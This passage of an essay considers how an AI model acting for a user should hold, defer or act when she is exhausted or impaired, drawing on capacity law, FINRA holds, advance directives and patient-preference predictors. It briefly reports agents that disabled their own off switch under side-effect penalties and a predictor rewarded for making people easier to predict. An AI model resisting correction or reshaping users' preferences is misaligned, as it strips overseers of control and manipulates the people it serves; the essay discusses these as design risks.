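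An assistant that estimates its error rate at 2% values accepting at 0.90 and asking for a week's delay at 0.58. With a penalty weight of 1, these values fall to 0.47 and 0.55, so it asks for the delay. With a weight of 0.5, they fall to 0.69 and 0.57, so it accepts. The weight has to be above about 0.8 to prevent this mistake, and nobody can know that threshold in advance.

In simple simulated environments, agents that preserved their ability to pursue randomly chosen goals still did their main task and avoided side effects that nobody had listed. This suits a misspecified value model, because the goals don't have to be the right ones. But Q measures what the agent could still achieve, and an assistant's designer would have to measure this for the woman instead, which is harder.

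*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested several versions of such penalties. In one task, the agent should take a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Some versions penalized differences from a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so the agent rescued it and then put it back on the belt. An assistant with this fault might cancel an unwanted subscription and then sign her up again. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment is meant to remove the incentive to undo what was just done.

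Some penalties that applied only to lost options led the agent to disable its own off switch, which would prevent people from correcting it. Penalties on any change in options, including gains, did not cause this, but they can also obstruct changes the person wants.

Preserving one person's options can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander in 400 random layouts. An assistant trying to keep the user's options open sometimes stood in the place the bystander wanted to reach, because it had no information about the bystander's goal. The woman's landlord would be in a similar position if her assistant asked him to keep the flat available indefinitely.

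Of the three methods, only sorting is easy to add to a product built on a language model, because such a product may have no explicit set of value models and no Q-values. Sorting also relies least on a model that might be wrong. After sorting, minimax regret could help choose between the remaining actions, provided someone checks that the value models differ about the decision.

### What capacity law says about waiting

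When someone can't make a decision, section 4(3) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 only requires whoever decides for them to consider whether the person is likely to regain the capacity to make it, and when. The wording is stronger in a guide from Cardiff University, under which others may decide unless the decision can wait until the person is likely to be able to make it.

Other parts of the Act also support waiting. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, and letting them sleep first is arguably such a step. Before acting for them, anyone must also consider whether the purpose could be achieved as effectively in a way that restricts their rights and freedom less. If a decision can safely wait until tomorrow, making it for them tonight is hard to justify on that test.

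The woman probably has capacity even at hour 22, since the law presumes it unless someone establishes otherwise. The Act therefore gives nobody authority to decide about the job for her. But if the law requires people to consider whether a delirious patient will recover before deciding for them, an assistant should have at least as much reason to consider the woman's recovery before ending her lease because she tapped "approve" while tired.

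### Holds on money

American brokers may postpone some transactions under a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under FINRA's Rule 2165, *Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a firm may put a temporary hold on a withdrawal or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer financially. The rule covers people aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of an impairment.

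Firms don't have to place holds, but one that does must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must give the reason to everyone authorised to trade on the account and to any trusted contact (someone the firm may call about the account), except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The hold expires after 15 business days. The firm can extend it by 10 business days if its review supports the suspicion, and by another 30 if it has also reported the case to a state regulator, agency or court.

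The rule is a good model for an assistant's hold because it requires a reason, notice, a review and an expiry date. But it is a poor guide to when a hold should start, because it protects customers from other people, not from their own bad judgement. A broker couldn't use it simply because the woman was selling shares after a night without sleep.

Some evidence suggests that letting financial professionals step in reduces abuse. States adopted laws based on a 2016 model act at different times, so researchers could compare changes in states with and without them. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) found that suspected cases fell by 4% to 6% and personal bankruptcies by 4.5%. A later draft, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (2022), found that financial crimes against older people also fell in FBI data, with larger effects for expensive crimes and isolated victims.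 The FBI data matter because a fall in brokers' own reports could just mean that they were reporting less.

Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* now gives the reduction as 15%, with no increase in misuse or complaints. An earlier version gave about 5%, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The evidence that there was a reduction still seems fairly solid, and it is better than FINRA's own review, which called its tools helpful and effective based on feedback from interested parties.

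Still, little of this may carry over to a tired person. According to Rice Business, the threat of an adviser's intervention is often enough to deter a thief. Exhaustion can't be deterred, so holds on an exhausted person's decisions would have to work by giving her time.

### Cars that stop

Some cars slow to a stop when the driver doesn't respond. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, a system that steers a car along its lane on a motorway signals the driver to take over when necessary. If she doesn't respond for at least ten seconds, the car can start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop. The driver can end this by taking control.

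When a driver becomes unresponsive, stopping the car works as a fallback even if the system has the wrong destination, because almost everyone would rather be stationary than have nobody in control. An assistant's fallback should likewise depend on as few guesses about the person as possible. For example, holding a letter requires fewer guesses than sending it.

The comparison has limits. A car stopped in a motorway lane is safer than an uncontrolled one, but it is still in danger. The system detects only whether the driver responds, so a drunk driver can end the manoeuvre by grabbing the wheel. The regulation shows what regulators were willing to permit, but it isn't evidence of how many crashes the manoeuvre prevents.

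### When waiting does harm

Doing nothing is worth 0 in the table only because the model defines it that way. For the feverish man who refuses a doctor, waiting until he recovers could kill him. While a court is deciding a dispute about a person's care, the Mental Capacity Act still lets others give life-sustaining treatment or do what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent a serious deterioration.

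An assistant should record a deadline for every decision it postpones and work out what happens if the deadline passes. If the person has a job offer that expires at midnight, postponing her answer beyond then is useless because the offer will be gone. The assistant should ask the recruiter for more time and, if the recruiter refuses, tell her plainly that she has to choose tonight.

Postponing also loses value when the person was never impaired. At a 10% error rate, when delay does little harm, postponing is worth 0.71. If the woman is rested, asking at once is worth 0.88, so a false alarm loses 0.18. If she is impaired, asking at once is worth 0.51, so a correct alarm gains 0.19. Postponing is therefore better than asking only if the alarm is right at least 48% of the time. The ordinary detector's alarms would be right often enough to justify postponing on the woman's sleepless nights (75%),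 but not for severe vulnerability in the general public (6%).

### Restricting a competent adult

A person may reasonably feel insulted when software decides she is too tired to run her own life. London and Heidari set four conditions for interfering with an otherwise competent adult's choice for her own good. Whoever interferes must know what the adult would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly. She must be missing a fact that would change her choice, there must be no way to tell her, and the interference must not burden her more than the danger justifies. Their example is a friend who pulls you off the wrong train just before it leaves. Stopping the train would be out of proportion.

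An assistant that blocked the woman from accepting the job would fail at least two of these conditions, because it may not know what she would choose and it can easily tell her that the letter commits her to leaving. London and Heidari add that anyone's certainty about another person's values is likely to be badly calibrated.

But the assistant can hold its own letter while leaving her free to write to the recruiter herself, and it shouldn't interfere if she does. That freedom makes the delay much less insulting to someone who can manage without the assistant, but it helps less if the person is a blind man who relies on his assistant to read and send every message. Refusing to send his letter comes close to forbidding him to send it, so the assistant should send it once he has clearly restated what the letter does.

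A hold is also less demeaning if it applies to everyone. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, whether or not they were drunk at the time. An assistant could hold every resignation, lease termination and job acceptance overnight unless the person had chosen otherwise or a deadline was near. It wouldn't have to detect impairment or label anyone as impaired. The delay would annoy people who had thought about the decision for months, but few people make such decisions more than once or twice a year.

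A general rule also gives people less reason to hide their condition. If the woman learns that saying "I'm exhausted" makes her assistant stop working, she will soon say that she's fine or disconnect her sleep tracker. Pilots have a similar incentive to hide illness, because admitting it can ground them. An assistant can reduce the problem by giving her useful help when she admits that she is exhausted. It could silence minor questions, ask for extensions and handle the errands she has already authorised.

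### Ending a restriction and contesting it

Restrictions tend to grow. FINRA's rule allowed holds of up to 25 business days when it took effect in 2018, and has allowed up to 55 since 2022. In August 2026, FINRA proposed raising the limit to 145, about 29 weeks, for cases where authorities need more time. It also proposed an optional delay of up to 10 business days for suspected fraud against customers of any age. One reason for longer holds is that investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year. But InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) quotes an industry group's objection to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong.

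An assistant's restriction should therefore expire by itself. For one sleepless night, noon the next day would be a reasonable limit. The restriction should end earlier if she has slept and says she is ready to decide. The assistant should extend it only if there is new evidence, such as a second night at the hospital, and not just because she hasn't replied or because it has seen no proof of recovery.

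When the assistant starts to hold something, it should tell her what it is holding, why, until when, and how to change the hold. FINRA allows two business days for this kind of notice, which would be far too slow for an impairment that lasts nine hours. She should be able to correct the reason directly, for instance by saying she slept on the train. If she disputes the hold itself, the assistant should immediately release anything low-stakes or reversible. For the acceptance letter, it could ask her to write in her own words what she is agreeing to and what she is giving up.

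An impaired person can also use all of these routes, which is a reason to make using them take a little thought, but not to close them. The people who need them most are competent adults whom the assistant has wrongly judged to be impaired. The person's power to stop the assistant should not change during the restriction.

She could also name someone in advance whom the assistant may contact, as brokers' customers can. According to the law firm Ashurst, brokers must try to get a trusted contact from non-institutional customers of all ages. Only 42% of investors have named one, so an assistant can't assume that its user will have done so. The contact could help her think or tell the assistant that it has misread her, but shouldn't be allowed to read her mail or accept the job for her. The assistant would also need an exception like FINRA's for contacts under suspicion, in case the person she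 named is the one pressing her to leave the country.

If she thinks the assistant keeps misjudging her, she needs someone at the company who can check the assistant's records and change its settings. The records should show each hold, the evidence for it and how it ended, and she should be able to read them.

When the hold ends at noon, the assistant should show her what it held overnight, say when the offer expires, and ask what she wants to do about the job. It shouldn't treat the end of the hold as approval to send the letter.

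## May the system act on what the person decided earlier, or would decide when well?

An assistant may act on an instruction the person gave while well, provided she meant it for a situation like this one and nothing important has changed since. A prediction of what she would choose when well carries less authority. It can justify holding a letter back or taking a small step she can undo, but not accepting a job for her. The assistant's own judgement of what is good for her should settle the matter only in an emergency.

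These distinctions matter when waiting does harm and the person's present answer may be unreliable. Suppose the recruiter refuses to give the woman another week, so the offer expires at midnight. Her assistant explains this, and she replies, "I don't know. Whatever you think."

The assistant could rely on an earlier decision, such as her instruction last month to accept any job abroad that pays a third more. It could predict what she would choose tonight if she were rested. Or it could judge her interests, meaning what would be good for her health, money and family, regardless of what she would choose. These approaches may conflict. She told it to accept, but her recent messages may suggest that she would now choose to stay if she were rested, and the pension may still make leaving better for her in the long run.

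American doctors usually follow a patient's earlier instruction if she left a valid one. Otherwise they ask relatives what she would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. If nobody knows, they act in her best interests.

### Instructions given in advance

In an advance directive, a person states while competent which treatments she wants or refuses if she later can't decide. These directives have been legally binding in Switzerland since 2013. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss doctors must comply unless the directive breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. Doctors who don't follow it must record why.

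In England and Wales, a person can bind doctors in advance to withhold a treatment but not to give one. Her refusal stops applying if she later does something clearly inconsistent with it, or if circumstances arise that she didn't foresee and that would have changed her decision.

An assistant should be more willing to follow an earlier instruction to hold back than one to go ahead. If the woman once wrote "never accept a job for me when I haven't slept", she will at worst lose this offer if the assistant obeys. If it follows her instruction to accept any well-paid job abroad, she could lose a home. She also gave that instruction before the family emergency, which she didn't foresee, so the assistant should remind her of the instruction but not act on it.

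Usually the person will have left no instruction. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, found two surveys of how many people with bipolar disorder had used the formal provisions for advance decisions in England and Wales. About 11% and 17% had requested treatments in advance, and about 10% and 6% had refused some.

### Software installed before the first drink

London and Heidari describe someone who knows that when drunk she will want to send messages she doesn't want to send when sober. Before going out, she installs software that blocks them. They regard this as justified paternalism because she starts the restriction herself, it prevents specific behaviour she can foresee, and it is brief and narrow.

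The case doesn't fully meet their general conditions, one of which is that the person must be ignorant of a fact that would change her choice. A drunk woman writing to her former husband at 2 a.m. may know every relevant fact but care less about the consequences than she will in the morning. Her earlier consent therefore seems to be the main justification for the software, which would be much harder to defend if her sister had secretly installed it. London and Heidari make a similar point about a relative who buys a monitoring system to keep an older person safe when that person would rather have privacy.

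They also suggest that older people could, in a calm moment, arrange for a system to disconnect scam calls or block gift-card purchases after a suspicious message. The woman could likewise make a rule that the assistant must hold any job acceptance she approves after 11 p.m.

She might still change her mind at 11.30. A rule she can cancel with one tap will do little for her when she is exhausted, but one she can't cancel at all will delay a sensible change of plan. Psychiatrists have faced a much harder version of this problem for decades.

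### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment during a future mental health crisis. The second name refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that a member of the treatment team also signs the directive, and that the person can't revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for.

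These directives suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes tend to recur, and between episodes people usually regain their capacity to make decisions. They can therefore plan for a state they have already experienced. The woman can do the same, since she has been exhausted before.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2017 survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder. When asked whether others should respect their advance plan even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, 77% thought this was a good idea and 10% did not. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons for their answer, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been formally detained there.

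Among supporters who gave reasons, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. But 40% of the opponents considered their thinking still valid when they were unwell. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and feared that a psychiatrist would push for a directive that covered mania.

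This is strong support, but from a selective sample. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and some of those who did were carers. The question also began by mentioning that some people think the idea is a good one. Most participants were presumably well when they answered, which matters because the dispute is over whether what a person decides when well may overrule what she wants when unwell.

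The Netherlands has had a law for such directives since 2008, but few people complete one and doctors rarely use one to impose care. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most said the main benefit was greater control over one's own care. One patient said she never became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission, so without the directive she couldn't get help in time. A psychologist described another patient who had asked for medication as soon as possible, because delay could double her hospital stay and recovery time.

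The interviews also showed that, in a crisis, staff couldn't always find the directive, carry out its instructions or agree that it applied. Some directives were out of date. The researchers recruited the patients through their clinicians, so they may have missed people with worse experiences.

A comparison of three European countries, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, cites evidence that psychiatric advance directives significantly reduce involuntary admissions. That evidence is about advance directives in general, so it supports planning ahead more than self-binding.

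The hardest question is when a self-binding directive should take effect. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent, but most respondents to Gergel and colleagues' survey seemed to assume that the person would already have lost the capacity to decide. The woman is probably still competent at hour 22, so an instruction to ignore everything she wants when tired would take decisions away from a competent adult.

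A milder instruction that binds only the assistant avoids most of this problem. If she decides at 11.30 that she wants the job after all, the assistant can remind her of the rule and give her the recruiter's address. She would then have to write the three sentences to the recruiter herself, which is a small obstacle compared with a locked ward but may be enough to make her think again.

### Approval after recovery

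Doctors sometimes justify overriding a patient by saying that she will thank them later. Owen, David and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* by asking patients about their treatment afterwards. Most who had regained capacity approved of it, even if doctors had overridden their wishes at the start. Patients who had not regained capacity were less likely to approve. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, this appears to be the first study to ask patients for their views after they regained capacity.

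People often side with their earlier or recovered selves against their ill selves, which is evidence for acting on what they decided earlier or would decide when well. But approval after treatment may partly reflect relief that it worked. And if clinicians treat continued disagreement as a sign that a patient still lacks capacity, they will count fewer objectors as recovered.

An assistant has even less reason to rely on later approval. If it accepts the job for the woman and she is happy abroad a year later, that doesn't show it was right about what she wanted that night, because she may have come to like a life she wouldn't have chosen.

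### The case for predicting her choice

If she left no instruction, the assistant could try to predict her decision. Earp and colleagues argue for doing this in hospitals in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, using the P4, the predictor trained on a patient's own material. A prediction might relieve some of the burden on relatives, who may agonise over being solely responsible for guessing what a patient would want. Earp and colleagues argue that it would also reflect the patient's own reasons and values.

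The proposal drew more than fifteen published responses. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, concede that language models are sensitive to the wording of a question and that nobody can fully verify such predictions. A patient who dies can't confirm what she would have wanted. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her enough that she answers differently than she would have before.

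They reply that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so researchers should compare the methods rather than demand certainty from any one. For example, researchers could use older data to make predictions about people who are close to losing capacity, then compare these with what the people say shortly before losing it and after recovering. They also want doctors to ask about an incapacitated patient's present attitudes, both as clues to her earlier preferences and because they may matter in their own right.

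This reply works well in a hospital, where someone has to choose a treatment and the patient can't. It applies less well to the woman's assistant, because she can still speak and the assistant can leave the letter unsent. A prediction would have to be better than her own doubtful answer, not just better than a relative's guess.

### Showing the evidence instead

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if the patient's messages and records contain her views on the decision, her family and doctors can read them directly and don't need the predictor. If they don't contain her views, the predictor fills the gap with patterns from other people while still sounding like her. It might infer from her ordering Chinese food and watching horror films that she would refuse life support. Even if that guess were right, it wouldn't be based on her values.

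Marchegiani proposes a retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and present them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The patient's family would then weigh them with the doctors.

This would help the woman a lot. Her assistant is confident partly because she once typed "I can't stand dithering". A value model may keep only a preference for quick decisions from that remark. A retriever would show her the remark itself, when she typed it, and that she had just left a bad meeting, so she could see at once that the remark had nothing to do with moving abroad.

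The dilemma is a little too simple, because a person who never discussed a decision may still have left many small pieces of evidence that together suggest an answer. A model might combine them better than a tired person reading 40 quotations. A retrieval system can also mislead the reader through its choice of quotations. Still, mistakes are easier to find in quotations than in a percentage from the model.

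Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, raises a different danger. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions can improve its score by making people easier to predict, so it has as much incentive to change their preferences as to report them. This seems unlikely to be a serious problem for a model consulted once about an unconscious patient, but it is much more worrying for an assistant that talks to the woman every day. If it keeps describing her as decisive, she may start to act that way, and its prediction will then look more accurate than it was.

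### Turning a prediction into a decision

In *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, Funer and Hempeler argue that following a patient's deliberate decision respects her autonomy more than following even a highly accurate prediction of her preferences. They accept that predictors may help when she left no guidance, but want more investment in digital tools that help people plan ahead. Sharadin would go further and consider requiring people to have an advance directive before they receive publicly funded non-emergency care.

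The two camps are closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft a directive. The person would then correct and approve it while well, which would make it her own decision rather than a guess about her.

On a quiet Sunday, an assistant could ask the woman what it should do if an important offer were about to expire while she was too tired to think. It could show her its own prediction only after she had answered. If she writes "let it go, unless I tell you otherwise in my own words", that largely solves the midnight problem. The company could ask a few such questions when someone first lets an assistant send mail.

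### Predictions as evidence of her interests

A prediction may also be useful without substituting for the person's own decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictors for best-interest decisions, which are common in intensive care. They argue that even if doctors can't respect a patient's autonomy by relying on data about other people, such data can help doctors judge more accurately, consistently and quickly what would be good for her.

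Treating the prediction as evidence about the patient's interests avoids the objection that it is being presented as her own view. If most people with her injuries would find a treatment too burdensome, that is relevant to whether it would be good for her. But a competent patient may reject such a claim about her interests.

In the woman's case, the assistant might have evidence that people who move abroad during a family illness often regret it. That would be worth one sentence in the message about the midnight deadline, but it wouldn't give the assistant the right to decline the job for her. How often strangers regret moving may also be a poor guide to whether she would, since her relative is urging her to go.

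### Wishes that change with pain, fear and hope

All these methods require first deciding which of a person's wishes to respect. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked 18 women several times about pain relief in childbirth. A month before labour, they tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. During active labour, their preferences shifted sharply towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back.

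In *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999), 168 cancer patients rated their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. The average patient's largest change within 12 hours was about 33 points. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being were the main predictors of the ratings. *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences* (Weeks, Cook and colleagues, 1998) found that patients who were more optimistic about surviving six months were more likely to choose life-extending treatment over comfort care.

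Preferences can therefore change within hours, but this doesn't show which ones are right. The women in labour knew something about the pain that they hadn't known a month earlier.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) for following the person's earlier decision. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and supposed that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argued that Margo could judge her critical interests only while she was competent, so doctors should follow her directive even though she now enjoys her life.

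Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people sign directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and that Margo can no longer revise hers. She argued that many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumes. She also argued that the present Margo may have so little in common with the woman who signed that it is unclear why the earlier woman should decide. In Dresser's view, doctors must protect the current interests of a patient who is still enjoying her life.

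Most of Dresser's objections are much weaker when the impairment lasts one night. The woman knows what exhaustion is like, can revise her instructions tomorrow, and is clearly the same person. But Dresser's objection that the woman's present experience also counts still applies.

That suggests asking when the person will feel the consequences. If the assistant accepts the job, the woman will have to live abroad after she has rested, so her settled preferences should count most. But she will still be exhausted when she has to get up for the 7 a.m. train, so if she wants to sleep, the assistant should rebook it even though she normally likes early trains. By the same reasoning, a woman in labour who asks for pain relief should normally get it, despite what she preferred a month ago, because she is in pain now.

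A person may also have a good reason for changing a settled preference. If the woman wanted to move last month but says tonight that she can't leave while her relative is in hospital, that reason will still exist in the morning. The assistant shouldn't attribute her change of mind to tiredness just because it contradicts the record. If her reason is instead "I can't face another email", it will probably disappear once she has slept.

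### The patient who refuses to sleep

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives an example that counts against acting on even very good predictions. Allan is confined to bed but alert. His doctor, Betty, is confident that he should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but the law requires his consent and she expects him to refuse. She may not slip it in with his other medicines, however sure she is that he is making a mistake, because the decision is his.

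Critch and Krueger want AI systems to be able to defer in this way, possibly even when a system believes it knows better what people will later prefer. This would protect the woman from an assistant that acts because it is confident. With the earlier values of +1 for a good acceptance and −4 for a bad one, accepting the job without her has a positive expected value whenever the model's error rate is below 20%. A predictor that was right 86.7% of the time, the agreement rate reported for the Singapore prototype, would gain her about 0.34 on average, so by this calculation the assistant should accept. Betty could probably make a similar calculation about the anaesthetic, but she would still have to ask.

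How a system decides when to defer also matters. Critch and Krueger contrast deferring when the human is more likely to be correct with deferring when the human will believe the system should have deferred. An assistant that is confident but wrong would almost never defer under the first rule. The second can accommodate a woman who wants to make her own decisions about where she lives, including bad ones, but it still requires the assistant to predict what she will believe, which a fixed rule that her "no" stops the letter does not.

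Allan is alert, so his case doesn't show what to do when a patient is delirious. Critch and Krueger warn against too much deference, since a system that shut down a city's electricity on one person's order could kill people. But the woman's refusal would mostly affect her own life, and she is awake enough to refuse.

At 11.30 p.m., the possible grounds for acting lead to different results:

| What the assistant has | What it should do |
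|---|---|
| Her rule against accepting jobs when she hasn't slept | Hold its letter, remind her of the rule, and leave her free to write herself |
| Last month's instruction to accept well-paid jobs abroad | Show it to her and ask whether it still holds |
| A 98% prediction that she would accept | Show her the evidence behind it, but not send the letter |
| A judgement that the job would be good for her | Tell her why in a sentence or two, but not send the letter |
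| A refusal from her tonight | Drop the letter |
| No rule against it, and an acceptance in her own words that shows she understands it | Send the letter |

"Whatever you think" is none of these, because she is asking the assistant to choose without having told it how. The assistant should say that it won't accept a job on that basis, tell her the main consequence of each choice, and let the offer expire if she doesn't decide. She may be angry about that in the morning, and if the job was right for her, it will be a real loss.

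### What an emergency changes

In an emergency, someone faces serious harm soon and there is no time for the usual ways of deciding. The offer's deadline does not create an emergency, because if the offer lapses, the woman will be roughly where she was before it arrived.

Doctors may generally treat a patient who can't consent if delay would endanger her life or health, but only as far as necessary. They can act in her interests without a detailed model of her values, because almost everyone would want to be saved.

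But an emergency doesn't cancel a known refusal. In *Malette v. Shulman*, which the Ontario Court of Appeal decided in 1990, a woman arrived at a hospital unconscious after a car crash. She was carrying a card on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood in any circumstances. The doctor knew about the card but gave her a transfusion because he believed she would die without one. She survived and sued, and the court upheld an award of $20,000. So an earlier instruction can outweigh even a strong judgement of someone's interests when there is no time to ask again.

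The feverish man described earlier doesn't want to bother a doctor. As long as he can explain what might happen and still prefers to stay in bed, his assistant should respect that and keep checking on him. If he stops making sense or no longer answers, it should call for help, because it can no longer inform him and an unnecessary visit is a small burden compared with the risk of leaving him alone. This comes close to meeting London and Heidari's conditions for justified paternalism, although the assistant is relying on what nearly everyone would want rather than on special knowledge of him.

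If he wrote while well that he refuses certain treatments, the assistant should still call the paramedics and give them his directive. They can examine him and judge whether it applies, which the assistant can't do from his messages. Its emergency authority covers only the call and the information the paramedics need. Telling his employer that he is ill and cancelling his holiday can wait until he can decide for himself.
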